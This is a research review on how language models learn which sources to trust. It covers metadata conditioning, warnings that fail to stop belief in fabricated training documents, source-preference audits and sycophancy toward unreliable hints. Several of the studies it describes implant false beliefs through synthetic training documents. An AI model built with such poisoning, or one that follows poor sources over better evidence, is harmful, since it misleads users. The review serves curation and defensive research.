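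However, the "useful" biographies in this experiment were simply the repeated ones. All the biographies were fictional, and the models learned which ones were worth memorising. Models might treat a website that kept repeating the same conspiracy theory the same way, so the result is weaker evidence that they learn which sources are accurate than the mention of Wikipedia suggests.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues tested the idea on real web pages in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025). For the first 90% of training, they put each page's domain name before its text. For the last 10%, they left it out so the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the average test results of ordinary training with 33% less data.

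The address also changed the model's answers. On a test of common sense, with no worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 54.7%. Adding the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board, lowered the score to 53.6%, and adding the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, raised it to 60.9%. The model's parameters were the same each time. It had apparently learned what kind of text to expect from each site, and a good imitation of an unreliable site includes wrong answers. The model can tell the two sites apart, but that doesn't mean it believes either of them when no address is present.

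Gao and colleagues also replaced the addresses with hashes, scrambled codes that still showed which pages came from the same site. They conclude from this and a test with topic labels that metadata helps mainly by grouping documents. A model can therefore benefit from labels that group related pages, even if those labels don't contain the word "wikipedia".

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi compared several kinds of metadata by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on educational web pages. When each page's full web address came before its text, the model performed as well after 60 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) as it did after 100 billion tokens of ordinary training. This gain appeared when the test prompts included five worked examples but nearly disappeared when they included none. Quality scores and labels for topic and format gave no clear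 benefit. The researchers also failed to reproduce the improvement reported by Gao and colleagues, perhaps because they used different data, models and evaluation software.

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, soon revised part of this. The earlier quality scores were whole numbers, and only three values appeared in the data. With a finer scale, training on 60 billion tokens also matched training on 100 billion without it. More specific topic and format labels helped too, though less. The table gives average scores on nine tests after training on 100 billion tokens.

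| Information placed before each document | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Domain name only | 47.2 |
| Quality score, coarse | 46.6 |
| Quality score, fine | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, coarse | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, fine | 47.3 |

These differences are modest, although the savings in training data are large. Adding the fine quality score to the full address gave no lasting benefit. The address identifies the site, but its last part also often summarises the page. Neither the domain name nor that last part worked as well alone as the full address, so some of the gain probably comes from knowing the subject. The quality scores estimate how educational a page is, not whether it is accurate.

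None of these comparisons set a reliable site against an unreliable one on a disputed fact. Keeping web addresses in the training text takes little extra compute and seems to help models learn, but developers can't assume it will teach models which sources to believe.

### Scattered errors and consistent ones

A model might also favour true statements without any information about their source. In March 2026 Konstantin Krestnikov proposed that this happens because true statements are easier to compress. If a correct rule explains thousands of answers, a model can store the rule once. Random errors have no such rule, so the model would have to memorise each one. A false but consistent rule is as easy to store as a true one, so the theory predicts that training won't filter it out.

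Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with 5,000 mathematics problems. Each appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, and in another they followed a single false rule for each type of problem.

The usual test asks whether the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one particular wrong solution. This is misleading when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose a model merely reproduces the frequencies in its training text, and a problem has 12 possible errors that it can't tell apart. It will give the correct solution a probability of 50% and each error about 4%. The correct solution wins easily, although the model has no preference for it. Krestnikov therefore measured the share

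P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error))

which equals 50% for a model that only copies frequencies, however many errors are possible.

With random errors, the correct solution received a share of 59.0% in a model with 86 million parameters, compared with 87.4% on the usual test. Smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions on this set of problems, though the measure understates their performance. With consistent errors, models of all sizes showed no preference for truth over a consistent falsehood. The correct solution's share was between 43.5% and 48.8%, which was below 50% largely because the false solutions happened to be shorter, and shorter text is easier to predict.

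Krestnikov's revised paper no longer presents compression as an established cause. If compression were responsible, the model should favour the correct solution more strongly over false rules that take more information to store. He compared rules containing 1, 4, 16 and 64 stored numbers, and the correct solution's share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% respectively. The first figure is also hard for the theory to explain, because that rule was perfectly consistent and the model still slightly favoured the truth. Another early result had seemed to show a large change when errors came from two false rules instead of one. The score on the usual test rose from 47% to 79%, but the correct solution's share stayed at about 48%.

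Predictability seems to matter more than length. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution's share was about 55% to 57% against random errors and about 50% against errors that followed a consistent rule. That share fell to between 43% and 45% when a visible digit in the problem determined which error appeared. The correct solution still beat the specific error in the training text, and the low share might only reflect greater uncertainty in the models' mathematical predictions.

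A test on Wikipedia text gave a similar result for consistent falsehoods. Krestnikov took 20,000 paragraphs and made a second version with systematic substitutions, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mix of the two versions preferred the true paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs, roughly chance. In the mathematics experiments, the model preferred consistent errors once they outnumbered correct solutions. It preferred them in 72% of pairs when they made up 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when they made up 80%.

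Scattered errors can be fairly harmless, even for a model with no bias towards the truth. If half the documents give 1911 for the town's bridge and the others are divided among ten years, 1911 will be the most probable answer. If the others all give 1913, neither year will be clearly more probable. Random vandalism on a wiki resembles the first case, while a popular forum myth or a coordinated hoax resembles the second. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are much larger than his and train on far messier text. But his results are a good reason to doubt that more training data will remove a falsehood that people repeat in the same form.

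### Preferences learned from ranked answers

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on judgments about which answers are better. One common method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), uses pairs of responses and makes the better one more probable relative to the other. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) found that all 12 search agents they tested favoured some websites over others. They then investigated whether this kind of training could be a cause.

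The researchers trained three models, each with eight or nine billion parameters, to choose between two products. The correct choice was always the product that better met the customer's request. The researchers replaced the real shops' names with invented ones, such as Kelto and Varnis. Kelto's name appeared on the better product in 50% of pairs in one version of the training data, 80% in another and 20% in the third. After training on 5,000 pairs, the models chose between products that met the request equally well.

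Before training, the models chose each shop about half the time, and training on evenly balanced data did not change this. When the target shop had offered the better product in 80% of training pairs, the models chose it between 70% and 75% of the time, and when it had done so in only 20%, they chose it between 24% and 29%. The models had learned to use the shop's name as a shortcut that usually gave the right choice without a comparison of the products, though no one had rewarded them for liking a shop.

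Using the clue was partly reasonable. In the 80% data, the target shop's name was four times as likely to appear on the better product as on the worse one (a likelihood ratio of 4), so it is useful evidence about a product whose details are missing. The mistake was to keep counting it after the descriptions had shown that the two products were equally suitable.

The same method weakened the models' existing preference for Amazon. Before this training, they chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress in 54% to 63% of pairs of equally good products. Training on pairs in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time lowered this to between 50% and 52%. When Amazon had the better product in only 20% of training pairs, the models chose it at most about 25% of the time.

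A developer who trains a model on ranked factual answers could accidentally create the same shortcut, for example if the better answers mostly cite newspapers and the worse ones mostly cite Reddit. Balancing the pairs might prevent this, though Song and colleagues tested it only on shopping. But a model trained on perfectly balanced pairs would also learn to ignore the source's record. That matters less when the model can compare two product descriptions directly. The text of a factual claim often doesn't reveal whether the claim is true, and then the source's record is some of the best evidence available.

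## Why labelling a document unreliable may not stop a model believing it

Several experiments suggest that putting a warning on an unreliable training document often fails to stop a model believing it. A model that understands the warning when it reads the document in a prompt can still come to believe the document's claims when it trains on the same text.

### Ten thousand documents about a race that never happened

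Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) named this problem in *Negation Neglect*. One of their fabricated claims was that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They supported it with about 10,000 synthetic documents, including Reddit threads about whether Sheeran should have spent £4 million on a training facility. They put warnings before and after the text that none of it was true. One warning, which Penman (2026) quotes in *Epistemic Goggles*, was not to treat "any part of the narrative as an actual account of events".

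The researchers then fine-tuned models (trained existing models further) on the documents and asked about the claims. Belief in the fabricated claims rose from 2.5% to 92.4% when the documents had no warnings, and to 88.6% even when they contained repeated warnings that the claim was false. Yet when the same model was given the documents in its prompt, it identified the claims as false.

Specific corrections worked better but still left belief at 39.9%. Negating the claim within its own sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100 metres", did work.

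A plausible explanation is the way models are trained. Even when a document opens with a warning, most of the words the model learns to predict still describe Sheeran's victory, and associating Sheeran with the race makes those words easier to predict. Penman suggests that the warning's small share of the text may be part of the problem. Mayne and colleagues also found that a model can reach parameter settings that reflect the warnings, but that further training tends to move it away from those settings.

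Penman got a similar result with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. After training on documents with warnings, the model identified the claims as fictional in only about 9% of its answers.

Warnings about behaviour seem to fail in the same way. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) trained two versions of a three-billion-parameter model on insecure code, one with the code marked "DO NOT USE" and one without warnings. The version trained without warnings produced insecure code 83.3% of the time, and the version trained with them did so 76.7% of the time. Without this training, the figure was 16.7%. Every answer from the model trained on warnings also reproduced the warning format, so the model had learned the warning as something that comes before bad code. The difference between the two trained models was not statistically significant. In a small study, that doesn't prove the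 warnings had no effect, but they clearly didn't stop the model from learning to produce insecure code.

### Disclaimers, experts and pretending

A model might repeat a false claim without believing it in any deeper sense. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish repetition from belief in *Believe It or Not*. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 synthetic documents for each false fact, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. One false fact was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

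The researchers asked the model about the implanted claims directly and gave it tasks that depended on them, such as writing code for a smart oven. They also had another model argue against the claims, and checked whether the first model's internal activity on these claims resembled its activity on true statements. The implanted beliefs usually survived these tests unless they contradicted basic knowledge.

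Slocum and colleagues then added a disclaimer to every document, saying that somebody had inserted it into models' training data "to make them believe something false". A longer version identified the false parts. Both weakened belief only in egregious claims that the model already had good reasons to doubt, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. They had little or no effect on plausible claims, even though the model easily spotted the disclaimers when asked whether the documents were trustworthy. Labelling a wiki page unreliable may therefore do little to stop a model believing a plausible error in it, such as a wrong date for a bridge.

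The researchers also tested whether the people and institutions in the documents affected belief. They had another model, Claude, rewrite the documents to attribute the claims to well-known, credible sources, to believable invented ones, or to nobody in particular. These changes made no real difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief somewhat on some tests, but that revision changed much more of the text, and one of the affected tests used technical language. Belief depended more on whether the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim clearly.

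This is weaker evidence about unreliable sources than it may seem, because the experiment compared respected experts with unknown ones, not with people known to be wrong. All the documents also supported the same claim, so the model never had to choose between a good source and a bad one.

Slocum and colleagues did find one instruction that prevented belief. They trained the model on conversations that began with a list of false facts and an instruction to pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction and asked normal questions, the model no longer believed the false facts. The researchers suspect that training changed how the model played a role but not how it ordinarily answered. The approach worked less well on documents than on conversations, so a curator can't simply paste the instruction above a web page and expect the same result.

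### How much the share of false statements matters

If a model ignores the warning label on a false statement, that statement counts as one more in favour of the claim. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) measured how the proportion of such statements changes a model's answers, but it did not test labels.

Researchers continued training four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, on statements about 52 well-established facts. Each fact had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. For example, the correct answer for what hockey players hit was a puck, and the wrong one was a ball. The researchers wrote the statements in the styles of encyclopedias, news reports, forums and social media, and varied the share that gave the wrong answer.

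| Share of statements that were false | Answers that repeated the falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55% |

Another 25% to 35% of answers typically matched neither version. When half the statements were false, the models still gave the correct answer somewhat more often than the false one, perhaps because they already knew these facts. Answers often stayed stable for a long time and then changed abruptly, so a developer who checks the model early in training and finds nothing wrong could still have a problem later.

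The percentages refer to statements about a particular fact, not to the whole training collection. A falsehood could be a tiny fraction of the web and still make up most of its content about one small town. If half the statements about the town's bridge are wrong, a label that has no effect on the model leaves that share at 50%, while deleting eight in nine of the wrong statements lowers it to 10%. If the results carried over, deletion would reduce the share of the model's answers that repeat the error from about 30% to about 5% to 9%.

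### Why models discount some tags but ignore warnings

These failures seem to conflict with the earlier finding that models learn less from text marked with a random tag if that tag used to accompany wrong definitions. It would be odd if a model could learn to distrust text marked with a meaningless string but not text labelled unreliable in plain English.

The main difference is that in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, believing definitions with the unreliable tag made the model worse at predicting other training text. Learning to heed the warnings about Sheeran didn't help the model predict anything else in the fine-tuning data.

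The experiments also measured different things. Krasheninnikov and colleagues mostly compared the two tags, and the model still learned something from definitions with the unreliable one. In the first stage, it answered slightly worse about people with wrong definitions than about people with no definitions, so a model can discount a bad source and still be misled by it. Mayne and colleagues tested whether warnings kept belief close to where it started, which is much harder to achieve, especially with 10,000 documents.

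*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) also supports the idea that a model has to learn through training what a label predicts. To make Qwen3-8B believe anything placed inside a "facts" tag in its prompt, Sutradhar and Roger trained it to predict documents that assumed a fact was true, each preceded by the tag containing that fact. They then put new false facts in the tag. The original model acted on such a fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt in 9% of its answers. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after 10,000. The tag had become useful to the model because it repeatedly predicted what the next document would assume. But this experiment taught the model to trust a label rather than distrust one, and the tag was still in the prompt when the model answered.

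The result about experts is harder to explain by a lack of history. Famous institutions have a history in a model's original training data, yet their names didn't make Slocum and colleagues' documents more convincing. A mention of an institution inside a story may be a weaker signal than a tag at the start of every document, or a source's reputation may matter little when 40,000 documents agree. The lack of history is still a good explanation of the difference between the tags and the warnings, but nobody has isolated its effect in these experiments.

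### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A researcher could train a model on an ordinary English warning in the same way as on the tags. In the first stage, some documents would carry the warning, and question-and-answer pairs elsewhere in the training data would contradict their claims. Other documents would carry a neutral sentence, and the question-and-answer pairs would support their claims. The second stage would use new claims labelled with one of the two sentences but with no question-and-answer pairs, so the model could judge them only by the label.

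The researcher would compare this model with one that had seen the warning without going through the first stage, and with one that had learned a random string instead of the warning. Some claims would appear in ten documents and others in 10,000. For one group of claims, the denial would appear in the same sentence as the claim. The experiment should also include a label the model has never seen, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model sometimes did better on definitions with a new tag than on definitions with the reliable tag.

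If the warning works only after the first stage, the missing history was probably the problem. If belief still reaches about 90% and only denials inside the sentence prevent it, the position of the denial matters more. If a label works with ten documents but fails with 10,000, that suggests repetition cancels its effect. The researcher should also compare belief with its level before training, because a difference between two labels could hide the fact that the model believes the claims under both.

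The test should also include sources that disagree, as in *Taken out of context* (Berglund and colleagues, 2023). Two named sources make conflicting claims about what various chatbots do, and demonstrations for some of the chatbots match the reliable source's claims. The researchers then check which source's claims the model follows for chatbots without demonstrations. This is closer to the choice a model faces when an encyclopedia and a forum give different dates.

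### Filtering, rewriting and correcting

Until a label is shown to work in training, a curator can remove or rewrite a false document. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested something close to both in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. They used Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The police had actually reported legal action against 183 people, 24 of whom faced charges of deliberately lighting fires.

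The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on the false posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text of the same length. They then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, without stating the false claim. After training on the false posts, the model said in 15 of 36 answers that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected versions and 1 of 36 after the neutral text. Correcting the posts and replacing them with neutral text, which resembles filtering, both prevented most of these false answers.

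Rewriting did better than filtering when the researchers asked how many people had faced charges for deliberately lit fires. The true figure was 24, and they checked whether each reply fell on the right side of two thresholds, 50 and 100. At the end of training, the result was wrong in 86 of 96 cases after the false posts, 68 after the neutral text and 48 after the corrected posts. Filtering removes a false statement but doesn't teach the model the true one, and the model trained on neutral text often guessed 133. No model reported the true figure by the end, even after training on the corrected posts.

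A rewrite also has to correct the right part of a sentence. In another experiment, passages that mentioned "arrests for arson" led the model to assert such arrests in 58.3% of answers, even when the passages gave the correct number, 24. Passages that mentioned charges instead never led it to assert arrests for arson, even when they gave the wrong number, 183. Correcting only the number would therefore have left the main error, the reference to arrests for arson, in place.

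Correcting a model afterwards is less dependable. Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capital cities in place of the true ones, then trained them on the true ones. The models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. But in a game that used their yes-or-no answers to pick a capital from eight cities, the choice was right only 10.8% of the time, slightly below chance. After the same correction, models that had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4%, and models that had first seen the false statements beside the true ones scored 82.7%. Further training on text that left out the false capitals didn't remove them either.

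Filtering before training is therefore the safest choice when a document is mostly false and has little else to offer, but filtering out a forum thread because of one bad claim could also discard twenty useful repairs. Rewriting the bad claim keeps the repairs, but the curator has to know what is true. A "disputed" tag on a wiki page shows only that editors disagree. The curator could put that doubt in the sentence itself, as in "Editors dispute whether the bridge opened in 1911", but Mayne and colleagues' success with direct denials doesn't establish that models would learn this kind of uncertainty correctly.

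### Training the warning into the answers

Penman tested two ways to teach a model that a document is fictional without relying on text inside the document. In the first, called in-context distillation, a copy of the model reads the document with a warning that it is fictional, then answers questions about it. The model being trained sees the document without the warning and learns to match the copy's answers, which directly trains it to treat the content as false.

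The second method, Goggles, uses a small separate network that changes the training updates. Penman trained this network on about 4,000 invented subjects, using answers from a model that had read the warning. The network could then process new documents without new questions and answers for each one.

The table shows how often Qwen3-8B treated the content as false. Sheeran and an invented dentist each had about 10,000 documents, while the novelists and the mixed group of invented people and things had six short texts each.

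| Training method | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without warnings | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents with warnings | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| In-context distillation | 95% | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Goggles | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |

Another version of Goggles taught the model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had planted the documents as a test. The model often mentioned this when asked whether the claims were real, but never when asked neutral questions. It had learned something about where the documents came from, which it had not learned from ordinary labels.

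These results suggest that models can store a warning if training makes them use it. But distillation needs suitable questions and answers for every subject, and producing them for millions of web pages would be expensive. Each Goggles network took about 190 hours of processor time on advanced AI chips. Penman tested the method only on small sets of added parameters in one eight-billion-parameter model. The method also stopped working when the later training used a lower learning rate, meaning smaller updates. Both methods taught the model to regard content as fictional, so they don't show how to teach it that a source is right 70% of the time.

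### Leaving the judgment until the model answers

A curator can also keep a doubtful document out of training and store it, with its warning, where the system can retrieve it. This uses models' existing ability to recognise false claims in a prompt, which both Mayne and colleagues and Slocum and colleagues observed. The curator can also update the warning when editors settle a dispute, without retraining the model.

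But a model can recognise a warning and still give it the wrong weight. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested Gemma and Qwen models on multiple-choice questions, with prompts that included a predictor's hint and stated how often the predictor was right. With four options, a predictor that is right 25% of the time is only guessing, so its hint should have no effect. A hint from a predictor that is right 0% of the time should make the hinted answer less likely. Both models still moved substantially towards the hinted answer in both cases, and they moved further when the stated reliability was 1% than when it was 5%.

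## Measuring which sources a model trusts when it answers

A developer who adopts a finished model usually can't inspect its training data, but can still find out which sources it trusts. The basic method is to change only the source named beside a claim and see whether the model's answer changes. If it does, the model has a source preference, a tendency to favour a statement because of its named source. Asking the model which sources it trusts is quicker, but its reply often doesn't match how it behaves.

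### The same fact under different names

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested which sources models trust, using facts and sources the models could not already know. They took 373 invented people, buildings, products and other entities, and changed one detail at a time to produce 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. Both versions of each detail were meant to be equally plausible. The sources, also invented, included government agencies, local newspapers, private individuals with common names, and social media users with names such as @GrantedMortal7505.

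The model first sees two tables without sources and has to choose answer A or answer B. It then sees the same tables again, each with a source. Its preference for the source of table A is

P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

The researchers take these probabilities from the model's prediction of the answer letter and rescale them so that A and B add up to 1. They repeat every comparison with the tables in the opposite order, because models often favour an answer based on its position.

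In this example with made-up numbers, table A gives 1911 as the year an invented bridge opened, and table B gives 1913. With no sources named, the model assigns a probability of 0.54 to the letter A and 0.36 to B, so the rescaled P(A) is 0.54/0.90, or 0.60. The auditor then attributes table A to a government agency and table B to a social media user.

| | Table A first | Table B first |
|---|---|---|
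| P(A), no sources named | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| P(A), sources named | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Source preference | +0.14 | +0.12 |

The average is 0.13, a preference of 13 percentage points for the agency. The 0.74 alone would overstate this preference, because the model already favoured 1911 without any source.

Whether 13 points is too much is easier to judge if the probabilities are converted into odds. With table A first, naming the sources raised the odds of 1911 from 1.5 to 2.85, a factor of 1.9. If the agency's report deserved a likelihood ratio of 4 and the user's contradictory report deserved 2, the odds should be multiplied by 4/2, or 2, and the model would be about right. Odds are also fairer when a model is already nearly certain, since a probability of 0.98 can't rise by more than 0.02 however much the model trusts the source.

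### Government first, social media last

Schuster and colleagues tested 13 openly available models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Eleven of them preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. The combined ranking put government agencies first, newspapers second, private individuals third and social media users last. No model had circular preferences, such as preferring newspapers to individuals, individuals to social media users, and social media users to newspapers.

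All the models preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. An individual's age, gender or academic title made little difference. Every model also gave more weight to a table with a named source than to one marked "No source available", even when the source was a randomly generated username, which gives little reason to trust the table. Showing the less trusted source's table twice could reverse these preferences.

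In a separate test, Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", but the models rarely chose it. When neither table had a source, it was clearly the best choice because nothing favoured either answer. Yet eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%, and only one gave it more than half. Naming the sources made little difference to the probability most models gave this option. A low probability is not necessarily a mistake in that case, however, because choosing the government's figure is easier to defend when the sources are named.

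The models in these experiments had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. They were also fairly old by the end of 2026. The ranking is good evidence that language models tend to learn a preference for institutions, but a developer should not assume that a newer model has the same preference, or has it to the same degree.

### Models that recognise a bad source and copy it anyway

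Ahdritz and Kleiman's SMeL Test is closer to what a retrieval system does. It uses whole documents that imitate Wikipedia, Reddit, 4chan, Encyclopædia Britannica, the *New York Times* and a fan fiction site, along with rambling text with no known author. The documents are labelled with web addresses and describe invented agencies, crimes and disasters. The instructions tell the model to disregard untrustworthy documents.

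The test has three tasks. In the first, only an untrustworthy document contains the answer, and the model should say it doesn't know. In the second, a reliable document and a less reliable one give slightly different figures, and the model should use the figure from the reliable one. In the third, the model writes a factual summary from two documents, each containing a different fact, and it makes an error if it includes anything from the less reliable document. The table shows error rates in percent, with Wikipedia as the reliable source in the second and third tasks.

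| Task | Less reliable source | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer | 4chan | 99.5 | 37.3 | 95.8 | 99.2 |
| Decline to answer | No known author | 99.3 | 46.7 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Resolve a contradiction | Reddit | 26.3 | 29.3 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Resolve a contradiction | 4chan | 10.2 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Resolve a contradiction | No known author | 15.2 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 27.7 |
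| Write a summary | Reddit | 72.3 | 67.3 | 72.8 | 70.0 |
| Write a summary | 4chan | 27.5 | 10.7 | 29.7 | 50.3 |
| Write a summary | No known author | 29.0 | 12.0 | 26.0 | 43.5 |

The models did best when a better source contradicted the bad one. When Ahdritz and Kleiman asked, all of them could say which source was more trustworthy. But when a bad source was the only one with an answer, most models copied that answer nearly every time. In one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro noted that fan fiction is not a factual source but later included a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction.

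Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 reason before they answer, while GPT-4o does not. Reasoning helped most with contradictions and much less with summaries, although o3 did worse than GPT-4o on contradictions when the conflicting text had no known author. The summaries that used Reddit are harder to count as failures than those that copied from 4chan, because Ahdritz and Kleiman class Reddit as potentially trustworthy. The fact from Reddit also didn't contradict Wikipedia, and a careful writer might have included it with a note about its origin.

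Some models from 2026 still recognise the better source without acting on it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave models invented scenarios in which two sources disagreed. One source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. They then swapped the records and measured how much more often the model chose a source's answer when that source had the better record. In a separate request, they asked the model which source had the better record.

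| Model | Identified the better record (%) | Effect of swapping the records (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 |

The researchers don't treat either answer as correct, because the dispute is unresolved. But if the records are the only relevant difference between the sources, a model that picks the more probable answer should change its answer whenever the sources' records are swapped, as GPT-6 Sol did. Qwen3.8-27B could identify which source had the better record but didn't use this when answering. The records also had almost no effect on GPT-5.4's answers, although it responded strongly to whether reports came from independent evidence.

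The layout of the prompt also affects the results. When Zhang and colleagues restated the facts about each source after the scenario, the effect on Qwen3.5-27B of swapping the records rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points. An audit therefore measures a model together with a particular prompt, and a developer should repeat it after changing how the system displays its sources.

### What models say they prefer

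*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) compared the sources 12 models said they preferred with the sources they chose. The researchers first asked the models directly to compare news outlets, academic publications and online shops. They then presented articles or products with equivalent content under different names and asked the models to pick one. The rankings from the two tests agreed closely for some models and kinds of source, and poorly for others. GPT-4.1-Mini, for example, seemed to favour news accounts with fewer followers when asked directly, but tended to choose accounts with more.

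Schuster and colleagues similarly compared the preferences models state when asked directly with those they show in their behaviour. In 139 of 195 cases, the stated preference was in the same direction as the behaviour but stronger. In 38 cases, it was significant and in the opposite direction. Asking directly therefore usually exaggerates a preference but sometimes reverses it, and an auditor can't tell which has happened without also testing the behaviour.

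Khan and colleagues also found that the form of a source's name can affect a model's preference independently of the source's reliability. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when it appeared under its full name, but only 53% of the time when it appeared as @apfactcheck. An audit should therefore present source names in the form the finished system uses, which may be only a web address.

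### When the preferred source has the worse answer

A model's preference for certain sources does the most damage when it leads the model to choose a result with worse content. Song and colleagues measured this with 12 search agents, models that run their own web searches and choose among the results. The agents handled 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers. Another model, which couldn't see the sources, judged how many of the user's requirements each result met.

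To find out which sites an agent preferred, the researchers compared results that met the same requirements and moved each result through every position in the list. The agents largely agreed on which sites to prefer or avoid. For instance, ten agents preferred Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia.

The researchers then compared pairs of results in which one met exactly one fewer requirement than the other. They counted only cases in which the agent chose one result and rejected the other. When the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from a site the agent avoided, the median agent chose the worse result 68% of the time. When the sites were swapped, it did so only 2% of the time. When both sites were neutral, it did so 19% of the time.

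The requirements don't capture everything that makes a product good, so results from preferred sites might have been better in other ways. To rule this out, Song and colleagues swapped the site names and addresses but left the descriptions unchanged. Agents chose the same product 19 to 65 percentage points more often, depending on the model, when it appeared under the name of a preferred site. The effect was smaller for hotels and papers.

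Agents also used the site to guess at missing information. When a request specified a price but the descriptions didn't include one, agents sometimes reasoned that a preferred shop was usually cheap. When the researchers added the same acceptable price to both products, the five models they tested chose the preferred shop's product 3 to 28 points less often. All five still chose it more than half the time, so guessing accounted for only some of the preference.

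Khan and colleagues found a similar effect with real news. For each of 3,855 events, models chose among three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the choices tended to follow the names, so these models would often pick a right-leaning article labelled with a left-leaning outlet's name. Telling the models not to favour any source did little, and occasionally made the preference stronger. Without the swap, an auditor might have concluded that the models preferred left-leaning articles.

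### Following a source that is never right

The most direct test of whether a model gives a source the right weight is to tell it how reliable the source is, because the correct response can then be calculated. The predictors in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* each suggested one of four options. Suppose such a predictor is right with probability r, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If the suggested answer is correct, the predictor names it with probability r. If it is wrong, the predictor names it with probability (1−r)/3. The likelihood ratio is therefore

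3r / (1−r)

This equals 1 when r is 25%, the rate of random guessing. It equals 0 when r is 0%, which should rule the answer out. As a check, an answer that starts at a probability of 25% should end at r.

The small Qwen and Gemma models followed predictors that were only guessing or always wrong, and they responded far too little to differences in accuracy. Raising a predictor's accuracy from 5% to 95% should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by 361, but it multiplied them by about 4.3 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma.

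The same models gave far too much weight to casual suggestions. Adding "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" multiplied the odds of that answer by at least seven on average. When the suggestion came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the odds still rose by a factor of about 1.6. But when a professor said that the answer was *not* X, the odds fell by a factor of about 22 in Qwen and 4.5 in Gemma. The models could evidently reject an answer when the sentence explicitly denied it, much as a direct denial worked in training when a surrounding warning failed, but they did not reject an answer because it came from a predictor who was always wrong.

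This calculation assumes that the model believes the declared accuracy. A sceptical reader might suspect that a predictor described as never right is sometimes right, which could justify a small move towards its answer. That suspicion would hardly justify following an answer attributed to a dog. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* tested only models with about two to three billion parameters, so its figures don't show how larger models behave.

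*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested four much more capable models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and the Terra and Luna versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It used questions that the models normally answered correctly and added a source that recommended a wrong answer. The models rightly followed the source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% and 90%. But the test didn't include a source worse than guessing. Most of the questions had ten options, so even a source with 20% accuracy did better than chance.

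A model can reject sources without judging them well. In a test by Shapira and colleagues, the suggested answer was wrong for half the questions and corrected the model's mistake for the other half. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's unsupported suggestion only 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a credible source such as a textbook, Opus 5 adopted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98% of the time. The source made less difference to Opus 5, which was harder to mislead but also harder to correct, and an audit with only false suggestions would have missed that it was harder to correct.

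### What else can look like a source preference

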